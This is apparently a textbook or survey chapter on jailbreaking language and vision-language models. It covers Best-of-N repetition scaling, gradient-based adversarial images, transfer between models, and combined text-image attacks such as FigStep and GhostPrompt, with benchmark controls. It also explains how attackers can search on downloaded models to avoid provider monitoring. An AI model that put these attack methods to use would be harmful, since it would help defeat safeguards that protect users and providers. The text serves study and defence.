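With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%, the same as for 100 rewordings tried on the imagined model that failed under one wording in 100. If $p$ is one in 10,000, reaching 63% takes 10,000 attempts.

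Repetition needs some randomness, because a model that always picks the most probable token will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) also randomized the prompts. They took 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 versions of each, with letters scrambled, capitals changed at random and characters altered, but still readable. A single unaltered request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time. With 100 altered versions, at least one worked for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000, for 78%. For GPT-4o, 10,000 versions raised the rate to 89%. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, though they counted partial answers if the information was relevant.

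With 500 attempts on three leading models, altering the text gave a success rate 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating it unchanged. Sending a successful version again produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. Many of these versions probably had only a modest chance of working and succeeded because so many were tried.

The success rate $\text{ASR}$ after $N$ attempts followed a power law on most models:

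$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ sets the starting difficulty, and $b$ sets how fast success improves with more attempts. Fitting the curve to the two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$. On that curve, another tenfold increase, to 100,000 attempts, would raise the success rate only from 78% to about 88%. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and were usually too low when the true rate was high.

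Repeated attempts also work well in combination with other attacks. Adding many-shot prompts reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274.

### Why the average follows a power law

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. The average over all requests falls much more slowly, as the fitted law describes. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to the mixture of easy and hard requests. The table shows an invented example with four equal groups of requests, each with a different chance of success per attempt.

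| Attempts | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Attacks on each group go from rarely succeeding to almost always succeeding as the number of attempts increases roughly a hundredfold. When one group's success rate nears 100%, the next group's has barely started to rise, so the average success rate rises by about 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in attempts.

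A true power law needs a continuous supply of ever harder requests. Suppose that near $p = 0$ the density of requests is $C p^{\,b-1}$. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, and the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, C p^{\,b-1}\, dp \;\approx\; C \int_0^\infty e^{-kp} p^{\,b-1}\, dp \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends only on $b$. When failures are rare, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is almost equal to the failure rate, which gives the fitted law. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the hardest requests must have this distribution.

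Their explanation also covers an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. Llama 3 8B was the only model that Best-of-N broke on every request within the limit, and its resistance fell faster than any power law because no very hard requests remained to slow the average. So $b$ depends on the list of requests as much as on the model, and a developer who tests on an easier list will measure faster improvement in the attack.

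The trained attacker in *David vs. Goliath* also succeeds much more often on some tasks than on others. Its success rate per attempt was 67%, but ten attempts solved only 80.4% of tasks, so it failed nearly every time on about a fifth of them. If the 67% rate applied equally to every task, ten attempts would almost always be enough. The untrained attacker solved 15.0% of tasks in ten attempts, close to the 15.8% expected if every attempt had the same independent 1.7% chance of success.

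### From polynomial to exponential growth

Adding an attack string to the request can remove the hard cases. In Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a post from Harvard's Kempner Institute, the average chance that all $k$ answers are safe takes the form

$$\text{failure rate of the attack} \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k}.$$

If $\mu = 0$, only the power law remains, but if $\mu$ is above zero, the exponential term eventually dominates. The value of $\mu$ depends on the safest requests through $\hat{p} = e^{-\mu}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the highest chance of a safe answer that any request approaches. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, $\hat{p} = 1$ and $\mu = 0$. If the added string leaves even the safest request with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer, $\hat{p} = 0.99$ and $\mu \approx 0.01$. Going from 100 to 1,000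 attempts then multiplies the failure rate by $e^{-9}$, or about 1/8,000, in addition to the power law's reduction, which is roughly half for an exponent of 0.28.

The result assumes that the answers to a given request are independent, that the share of requests near the safest end follows a power law, and that $k$ is large. Halder and colleagues tested it with GCG and AutoDAN strings on open Llama and OLMo models, using Mistral-7B as the judge. The small Llama 3.2 3B moved towards exponential growth under attack, but the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 still followed the power law. The change therefore depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

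Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and if the model has even a tiny chance of answering it on each attempt, failures will fall exponentially after enough attempts. A power law measured up to 10,000 attempts therefore shows only that the list still contained requests too hard for that many attempts, not that some requests are nearly immune.

### When the provider is watching

These curves assume that the attacker can keep trying. On a hosted service, every failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice, and a Best-of-N attack may send thousands of scrambled versions of the same harmful request. Suppose the provider closes the account after any failed attempt with probability $q$. The chance $S$ of a success before that happens satisfies

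$$S = p + (1-p)(1-q)S, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{p}{p + q - pq}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$, the attacker succeeds about 17% of the time, however many attempts they plan. If each attempt has a 67% chance of success, as with the trained attacker in *David vs. Goliath*, the attacker succeeds about 98% of the time. Monitoring therefore works much better against plain repetition than against an attacker whose attempts usually succeed.

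A real provider's $q$ won't be constant, and an attacker can open new accounts, which takes time and perhaps money. The attacker can also make most of the failed attempts on a downloaded model, where there is no account to close, and then try the successful prompts on the target. How often prompts transfer depends on the target. Of 42 prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o but only 6 on Claude 3 Opus.

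A universal jailbreak would work on many later requests, spreading the risk of the search across them, whereas Best-of-N has to search again for each one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

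## How can changes to an image's pixels steer a vision-language model?

Gradient search works better on images than on text because the attacker can take tiny steps instead of swapping whole tokens. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, and an attacker can change any of them by as little as 1.

Changing the pixels also gives an attacker partial control over the vectors that enter the language model. Users cannot type these vectors into a chatbot. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a 224 × 224 pixel image fills 32 token positions. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) counted about $10^{362507}$ possible images for those positions, but at most $10^{128}$ texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary. When they ran their attack through text instead, the search took about 12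 times as much computation.

### How invisible changes add up

Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the attacker move each one by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the range, which is hard to see. The attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way. If the weights have an average size of 0.001, the score rises by

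$$150{,}528 \times \frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \approx 4.7.$$

If the score is the logarithm of an answer's odds, these pixel changes raise the answer's probability from 1% to about 53%, even though each changed number adds only about 0.00003 to the score. The directions of the changes are essential, because changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01.

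Because a real network is more complex than a single weighted sum, the best direction to change each pixel shifts as the picture changes. An attacker therefore does much better by recomputing the gradient after each step. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* on LLaVA-7B, an open model that answered 70.0% of questions about ordinary photographs correctly. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, a single step lowered accuracy to 57.2%, and 100 steps lowered it to 27.1%.

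### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for taking these repeated steps is projected gradient descent. The program computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, then moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. If a value ends up too far from the original, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. It then repeats the process:

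$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x_0,\,\epsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $x_t$ the picture after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ the step size and $\epsilon$ the limit on the change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and "clip" enforces the limit. With a limit of 8 levels, a pixel value that starts at 120 stays between 112 and 128.

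If an attacker wants a particular answer, the loss measures how improbable that answer is, as in GCG. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker uses the loss for the correct answer and changes the minus sign to a plus to increase that loss.

A larger language model does not seem to protect against these pixel changes. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA lost about as much accuracy as the 7-billion-parameter version. Adding a second encoder did not solve the problem either. Accuracy still fell from 74.4% to 30.3% when they perturbed only the image sent to one of the two encoders.

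### The first jailbreak images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues asked whether chatbots trained to be harmless would stay harmless when an attacker used computation to find inputs that make them misbehave. The better of two existing text attacks made the chatbot Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. The researchers suspected that this showed the attacks were weak rather than that the chatbot was robust, so they built test cases on GPT-2 for which they already knew a working text existed. The better attack found one in only 11% of them.

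Carlini and colleagues attacked four versions of three open models by changing an image's pixels, and every attack succeeded within 500 steps. They set no effective limit on the pixel changes, but the changes were small. They counted an attack as successful if the targeted toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the output, which is a much lower bar than eliciting useful instructions for a crime. They conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too, and the GCG search soon did.

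Qi and colleagues showed that one picture could weaken refusals on many requests. They collected 66 insulting sentences and used 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent to find a picture that made a model more likely to write them. They then gave the model this picture with harmful requests. In one example, they started from a photograph of a panda and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255. MiniGPT-4 then answered requests that it usually refused, including one about a crime unrelated to the 66 sentences.

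The researchers compare this to prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input on a few examples instead of changing its parameters. On this view, the picture acts like a prompt that puts the model into a generally harmful mode. The early models may also have been easy targets because adding vision to a language model can accidentally undo some of its safety training, as Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*.

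A third project from 2023, *Image Hijacks* by Bailey and colleagues, used images for a wider range of goals, including making a model output a chosen text, leak the contents of its prompt or spread disinformation. They also tried building an image using two models at once, but could not show that it worked on other models.

### Images that keep a model writing

An attacker can also use a picture to waste the provider's computing power by making the model keep writing. A model normally stops when it produces a special end token. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for pixel changes that make this token less likely, especially after punctuation, where models most often stop. The search also favors changes that shrink the vectors inside the network as it writes, which tends to make the model repeat itself.

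The researchers changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels over 300 steps and capped answers at 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average answer length for 200 photographs.

| Model | Original photo | Random noise | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 68 | 1,020 |
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 86 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 88 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 75 | 554 |

The noise was subject to the same limit as the attack but had almost no effect, as expected from the linear argument. With LingoLoop, Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 33 seconds per answer instead of 2 and used about 16 times as much energy. When Fu and colleagues raised the cap on answer length to 32,000 tokens, the average answer exceeded 23,000 tokens, up to 367 times the usual length.

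Most of the effect comes from suppressing the end token. On 100 photographs, suppressing it equally after every kind of word produced 844 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the full method. Settings that discourage repetition did not shorten the answers. A low cap on answer length limits the extra computation, but it also cuts off long answers that users want.

### When the question changes

Rewording the text that accompanies an image can partly undo an attack on its pixels. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used their strongest attack to lower LLaVA-7B's accuracy from 70.0% to 26.7%, then had another model reword the questions. This raised accuracy to 48.8%, recovering about half of the loss.

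The effect was larger when the model wrote captions. On a measure of similarity to human captions, it scored 119.0 with clean pictures and 12.5 with perturbed ones. Putting a random string of characters before the instruction raised the score on perturbed pictures to 94.6. A warning that the picture might be perturbed raised it to 91.5.

Gibberish worked about as well as the warning, so the model probably wasn't acting on what the warning said. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that models attend more closely to their inputs when the inputs are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that the program had fitted the pixel changes to one exact text, and they worked less well with almost any other.

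LingoLoop's results support the simpler explanation. The altered pictures produced 2,048 tokens with the original question, which was the test's limit, but only 550 to 611 with four similar requests. Those answers were still about four to eight times as long as the ones for clean pictures. Even an unrelated question about which planet is closest to the Sun got an average of 129 tokens instead of 10.

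An attacker can prepare for different questions, however. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, looked for pictures that would make a model answer "unknown" whatever anyone asked. The obvious approach is to add up the losses for several questions, as GCG does for several requests, but the benefit levelled off at about ten questions. Their method, CroPA, also makes the questions harder during the search:

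$$\min_{\delta_v} \max_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_v + \delta_v,\; x_t + \delta_t),\, T\big)$$

In this formula, $f$ is the model, $x_v$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the set of vectors for the question, and $T$ is the answer the attacker wants. The program adjusts the pixels through $\delta_v$ to make $T$ more likely, and the question's vectors through $\delta_t$ to make it less likely. The picture therefore has to work even with difficult variants of the question. After the search, the attacker discards $\delta_t$ and uses the picture with ordinary questions.

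With pixel changes limited to 16/255, CroPA did better overall than the simpler approach on all three open models tested, whether the search used one question or 100. Luo and colleagues also propose that people alter their own photographs to stop models from extracting personal details.

Rewording the question is a less dependable defence than the recovery in accuracy suggests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who expected it. It may also do little against images like those Qi and colleagues made, since their search did not use a question.

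### Does an image built on one model work on another?

All these searches need gradients, so a picture meant to attack a closed model has to be optimised on an open one and still work on the closed one. Schaeffer and colleagues largely failed to find pictures that transferred. They used more than 40 open models and optimised 512 × 512 pictures for 50,000 steps. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful the answers were and how useful they would be to an attacker.

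The attacks succeeded on every model they targeted directly, typically within 500 steps. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model. An image built using eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

The exceptions involved nearly identical models. When two models started from the same parameters and differed only in some extra training data, an image built on one raised the other's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built on. Building an image on eight close relatives of the target usually brought the target's score near its maximum, but an attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

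Jailbreaking eight models with one picture took no more steps than jailbreaking a single model, which suggests that the pixels give the search far more freedom than it needs. Schaeffer and colleagues think this freedom may be why the pictures don't transfer to other models, since so many pictures work that the search may find one that depends on quirks of the attacked models. They suggested that constraining the picture might help it transfer.

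Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned Niu and colleagues' earlier report of successful transfer, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and did not report how often the models complied without the attack. When they gave LLaVA one of that paper's example requests without an image, it wrote almost the same harmful answer.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, improved transfer between models by adding constraints. They built one picture on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. At each step, they randomly shifted, rotated and resized the picture, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The loss also rewarded words close in meaning to the target answer, instead of requiring exact tokens. The result was a visible pattern with letter-like shapes. The researchers argue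 that models share a sensitivity to such shapes because many learn to read text in pictures.

On the AdvBench list of harmful requests, five other open models gave harmful answers 52% of the time, compared with 6% without the attack. Without the constraints, the success rate on one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 35.8% to 2.3%. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results, in which unconstrained images also failed to transfer.

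Some of the 52% comes from text, because Cui and colleagues also add instructions about how the model should answer. On a version of LLaVA, these instructions alone succeeded on 91% of requests, and adding the picture raised this only to 93%. On the three other models in that comparison, however, adding the picture raised the average from 4% to 46%.

The attack transferred less well to commercial models. On a milder set of requests, it raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 32% across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models, so the result is weak evidence of how the attack would affect the strongest ones.

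Subtle perturbations built on one model can work on others when the goal is easier than a jailbreak, such as making answers longer. LingoLoop's images, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lengthened that model's answers ninefold. They raised the 32-billion-parameter version's output from 195 tokens to 357, while random noise alone raised it to 231. On GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they produced 23% and 31% more words than an older attack of the same kind. CroPA's images hardly transferred, with success rates near zero on models of a very different design and about 10% between two related models.

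Cui and colleagues also cite research on hidden perturbations that change what a model recognises in a picture. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported that such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. These attacks only have to make the model misread the picture, whereas a jailbreak also has to overcome refusal training, which probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

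## How do text and image work together in an attack?

An attacker can use a picture to supply the sensitive part of a request, so that the typed words look innocent, or to make a harmful request look legitimate. Neither requires altering the picture's pixels. Jain and colleagues call these attacks composite jailbreaks, and point out that a check on the text or the image alone can miss harm that appears only when the model combines the two.

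The success rate of an attack that combines text and image means little without a control, because the text alone may have been enough. In Cui and colleagues' tests on one version of LLaVA, for instance, the accompanying instructions accounted for nearly all of the success.

### Writing the request inside the picture

The simplest method puts the request in the image as readable text instead of typing it in the prompt. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reworded each harmful question as the title of an unfinished list and saved it as black text on a white background. The typed prompt asked the model to complete the list without naming its subject. The attack needs no gradients and almost no computing power.

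The researchers tested 500 questions on six open models, with five attempts at each question, and people read the answers. With the attack, at least one attempt succeeded on an average of 82.5% of questions, compared with 44.8% when the researchers simply typed them. Part of that gap comes from CogVLM, which went from 8.2% to 87.0%. Its low starting figure came mostly from misunderstanding questions that had no picture, rather than from refusing them. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52% for typed questions and 82% for the attack.

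Gong and colleagues also ran controls on 50 of the questions, which separate the effect of the picture from that of the wording.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% |
| All of FigStep's words, typed | 60% | 30% |
| FigStep's picture, no typed text | 4% | 34% |
| Plain question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% |
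| FigStep | 92% | 90% |

Moving the sensitive words from the text into a picture, without changing the wording, raised the success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA and from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4. A picture of the plain question worked much less well, and never worked on LLaVA, so the attack needs the unfinished list as well as the picture.

Rendering the instruction as an image no longer gives an attacker a general advantage. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of framing them, five kinds of picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction (typed or rendered in an image), and tested all 16,320 combinations on each of 16 models. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and rendered ones 40.6%. Excluding cases where the model misread the rendered text raises the second figure only to 42.3%. The FigStep study used different wordings and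 models, so the reversal doesn't prove that developers have fixed the weakness it exposed.

### Pictures that supply the context

A picture can show the subject of a request, so that the typed question can refer to the picture instead of naming the subject. MM-SafetyBench, a set of tests by Xin Liu and colleagues, joins a generated picture of the subject to an image of the key words.

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, tested this method with matching and mismatched pictures. When they asked LLaVA about fraud, 8.8% of attempts succeeded without an attack, 59.2% with pictures made for fraud, and 6.1% with pictures made for a different category, illegal activity. For questions about physical harm, the figures were 15.2%, 65.1% and 4.9%. The content of the picture clearly mattered. Mismatched pictures were less effective than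 no attack, apparently because they confused the model about the question.

Wang and colleagues used a different kind of context. They left the harmful request in the instruction and added a picture that might make it seem more acceptable, such as an identity card. Without a picture, 34.8% of attempts succeeded. With a blank image, random noise or a nature photograph, the success rate was between 35.5% and 37.0%. With relevant pictures, it ranged from 43.2% for a dangerous scene to 47.7% for an authorisation document, so most of the increase came from what the picture showed. A picture of a document doesn't prove who is asking, but it added about 13 points, roughly as much as an appeal to authority added in Meincke and colleagues' text-only experiment.

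### Splitting the meaning

An attacker can also divide a request between text and image so that neither half is harmful on its own. Suppose the cinema's chatbot, which must not give away endings, now accepts pictures. The ending of a new film reveals who the masked thief is. It also reveals that the detective's coat is green, since the coat appears only in black and white until then. A user can attach either of two official posters and ask either of two questions.

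| Poster | "Who is this?" | "What colour is the coat?" |
|---|---|---|
| Masked thief, in colour | Gives away the ending | Harmless |
| Detective, in black and white | Harmless | Gives away the ending |

A text-only filter receives two ordinary questions, and an image-only filter receives two official posters. A text filter that blocks "Who is this?" also blocks an innocent question about the detective, and an image filter that blocks the thief's poster also blocks an innocent question about the thief's coat.

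Adding up the two filters' scores doesn't help either. Let the text filter give the questions danger scores $t_1$ and $t_2$, let the image filter give the posters scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let the program block any pair whose total exceeds $\theta$. To block both harmful pairs, it needs

$$t_1 + p_1 > \theta \quad \text{and} \quad t_2 + p_2 > \theta,$$

so all four scores together must exceed $2\theta$. To allow both harmless pairs, it needs

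$$t_1 + p_2 \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad t_2 + p_1 \le \theta,$$

so the same four scores must total at most $2\theta$. No set of scores can do both. The program needs a check that considers the question and the poster together.

Such a check is also harder to build. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced a benchmark for these cases, lists three abilities a model needs: integration, knowledge and reasoning. The chatbot has to connect "this" with the figure on the poster, know the plot, and work out that the name would spoil it. A model can fail at any of these steps even if nobody has tampered with the input.

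### Hiding the subject in an innocent-looking picture

In the cinema example, both posters are innocent. If the subject were forbidden, an attacker would have to show it, and an image filter might recognise it. In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) avoided this by computing a picture that looks harmless to a person but that the model's image encoder treats as the forbidden subject. They paired it with a vague typed request that referred to whatever was in the picture.

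If $h$ is the vector the encoder gives for the forbidden subject and $I(x)$ the vector for a candidate picture $x$, the search looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \lVert h - I(x) \rVert_2.$$

The language model doesn't appear in this formula, so the attacker needs gradients only from the encoder, which developers often take from a public model such as CLIP. The search takes 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor. The attacker can also pair one picture with many different requests, because the search doesn't use the typed text.

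Shayegani and colleagues tried four choices of $h$, with the same typed requests for each. Three volunteers judged the answers.

| What the encoder vector represented | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| A written description, through CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of the words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of the object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture with both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

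The top row is a control that used the same typed requests and search method. The attack almost never succeeded there, so neither a vague request nor an optimised picture is enough by itself. CLIP places text and image vectors in separate regions, and Shayegani and colleagues suspect that a picture optimised towards a text vector is unlike anything the model has learned to interpret. They attribute LLaMA-Adapter's lower rates to its poorer understanding of images, not to better safety training.

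### Testing whether a model uses both parts

A benchmark meant to test whether a model combines text and image can easily end up testing only whether it checks each one separately. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) separates cases where the picture carries most of the risk from cases where the text does. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) distinguishes four categories: an unsafe picture, an unsafe text, both unsafe, and a safe picture and safe text that become harmful together. A model could do well on the first three by examining each part separately, so only the last category tests whether it combines them.

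A test that pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same image can still be solvable from the text alone. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) examines MOSSBench, which includes such pairs. The researchers replaced every photograph with a blank grey rectangle and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to tell the two kinds of request apart. It scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score on these pairs is therefore no evidence that a model considers the photograph. When every request about a given picture has the same label, a model can instead ignore the words.

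The cinema table avoids both shortcuts, since each question and each poster appears once in a harmful pair and once in a harmless one.

Writers of such tests also have to keep the harm out of the question's wording. The instructions for generating examples in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) include a "text-only reader test", which requires the question to look innocent to anyone who can't see the picture. For example, a question about a street with security cameras fails because its wording is already evasive. Each picture also comes with a harmless question, which discourages a model from refusing every question about that picture.

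Researchers can measure how much a picture contributes to an attack by varying the picture while keeping the query fixed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) does this by combining a harmful, an unrelated and a neutral query with eight image conditions: no image, a blank one, noise, a safe photograph, a harmful picture, and three styles of rendered text. If a harmful query succeeds as often with noise as with a harmful picture, the picture's meaning did not contribute to the attack's success.

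### Optimising the picture, then the text

Ying and colleagues' attack optimizes the image first and then the text. They used projected gradient descent for 3,000 steps, changing each pixel value by up to 32/255, to find an image that made agreeable replies more likely. They left the text prompt empty during this search so that the image wouldn't depend on a particular question. Then they kept the image fixed and had ChatGPT rewrite the question for up to five rounds, using the target model's failed answers as feedback, much as PAIR does.

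Averaged over 13 categories, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers rose from 42.8% without an attack to 79.5% with one. The rate without an attack was high largely because of categories such as health and financial advice, where an answer counted as harmful if it lacked a disclaimer or a risk warning. Questions about illegal activity show the attack's effect more clearly.

| Target | No attack | Picture and text optimised |
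|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 7.6% | 83.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 2.1% | 59.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 3.3% | 50.8% |

The researchers then removed one part of the attack at a time on MiniGPT-4. Replacing the optimised picture with the original photograph of a panda lowered the success rate. Removing the text optimisation, by going back to the original question, lowered it by up to 49.5%, so the optimised picture alone was far from enough. In a smaller test with ten questions on each of two crimes, a white image, random noise and the panda all did worse than the optimised picture. An ordinary picture of the subject, with no pixel optimisation, reached a 50% success rate for one of the crimes.

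These controls show that both parts contribute, but not that each depends on the other. The rewriting stage gives the attacker five tries and a capable assistant, which would also help against a text-only model. The attack's success rate averaged 22.5% lower against commercial services (Gemini and three Chinese chatbots) than when the researchers transferred it between open models.

### GhostPrompt: one text for many pictures

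An attacker who writes the text may not know which picture will accompany it. *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an attacker adds an adversarial suffix to a useful prompt and publishes it on a sharing site. A user copies the prompt, adds a photograph and gets the attacker's chosen reply, such as "I'm sorry", instead of an answer. The experiments use only harmless replies like this, so they measure control over the output, not whether the model will break its safety rules.

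A suffix found with a single photograph tends to depend on that photograph. CroPA, Luo and colleagues' method, dealt with the reverse problem by making the questions harder while it searched for a picture. GhostPrompt makes the pictures harder while it searches for a text:

$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{v} \Big[ \max_{d} \, \mathcal{L}(s,\, v + d) \Big]$$

Here $s$ is the suffix, $v$ is a photograph and $d$ is a change to its pixels. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how improbable the attacker's chosen reply is when the model receives the altered photograph and the ordinary prompt followed by the suffix. The program improves the suffix at every step. At regular intervals, it also adjusts $d$ to make the current suffix less effective, then continues improving the suffix against the harder photograph. When the search ends, the attacker keeps the suffix and discards the altered photographs.

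GhostPrompt also searches for tokens differently from GCG, which uses gradients to shortlist swaps and then tests them. GhostPrompt doesn't commit to any tokens until the end. For each position in the suffix, it keeps a score $\theta_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_j + G_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((\theta_k + G_k)/\tau\big)}$$

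In Gumbel-Softmax, the model receives a weighted average of all the token vectors instead of a real token. The random noise $G_j$ makes the program explore different tokens, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the leading token.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ and scores of 2, 1 and 0. Without noise and with $\tau = 1$, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model receives the blend $(0.76, 0.33)$. If the gradient shows that a little more of the second token would help, the program can raise that token's score slightly to shift the blend in small steps, as it can with pixels. With $\tau = 0.5$, the blend becomes $(0.88, 0.13)$, which is closer to the first token's vector. This matters because the program finally has to replace each blend with its highest-scoring token, and the model's output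 may change when it does.

The program adjusts every position at once, which helped cut search time by about 70% compared with other white-box methods. It also rewards suffixes for being fluent and for having internal vectors that resemble those of ordinary instructions rather than harmful ones. On MiniGPT-4, removing the reward for resembling ordinary instructions lowered the success rate from 62.0% to 55.8%, while removing the fluency reward made almost no difference.

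Zeng and colleagues tested four older open models on photographs from two standard collections, MS-COCO and ImageNet. They compared GhostPrompt with eight other methods, including PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and a version of GCG that combines gradients from several photographs. The table gives the share of MS-COCO photographs for which the model produced the target reply "I'm sorry".

| Model | GCG on several photographs | Best of the eight other methods | GhostPrompt |
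|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43% | 46% | 62% |
| BLIP-2 | 40% | 41% | 60% |
| InstructBLIP | 35% | 35% | 55% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28% | 28% | 32% |

On ImageNet photographs, GhostPrompt's success rates were within about one percentage point of these. The paper's headline gain of "over 30%" is relative, and in this table the difference ranges from 4 to 20 percentage points. Results for another target, "Yes", are harder to interpret because many of the questions can be answered yes or no, and the main comparison doesn't include how often the models output "Yes" without a suffix.

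As a control for the altered pictures, Zeng and colleagues also optimised a suffix on 1,000 ordinary photographs. Its success rate rose quickly but levelled off well below that of GhostPrompt, which by default uses only 20. So the harder, altered pictures help more than a large number of ordinary ones. Once the suffix is finished, though, the attack works to the extent that the model stops responding to the picture. With the ordinary prompt, the model's strongest signals for its first word varied from photograph to photograph, but with the suffix they formed one tight cluster.

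A filter that blocks improbable text reduced GhostPrompt's success rate on MiniGPT-4 to 12.7%. Repeating the ordinary prompt before the suffix made the whole input look more normal and raised the success rate back to 45.9%. Training the model on examples of the attack lowered the success rate from about 60% to 20%, but accuracy on normal questions also fell, from about 92% to 65%. Zeng and colleagues report that the attack has had limited success on commercial models such as GPT-4V.

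### What the picture adds on commercial models

*MMJailBench* includes several commercial models that were recent when Wang and colleagues published it in August 2026. The table gives each model's average attack success rate and, for each part of the prompt, the gap in percentage points between the most and least successful options.

| Model | Average success | Gap between framings | Gap between kinds of picture | Gap between typed and rendered |
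|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
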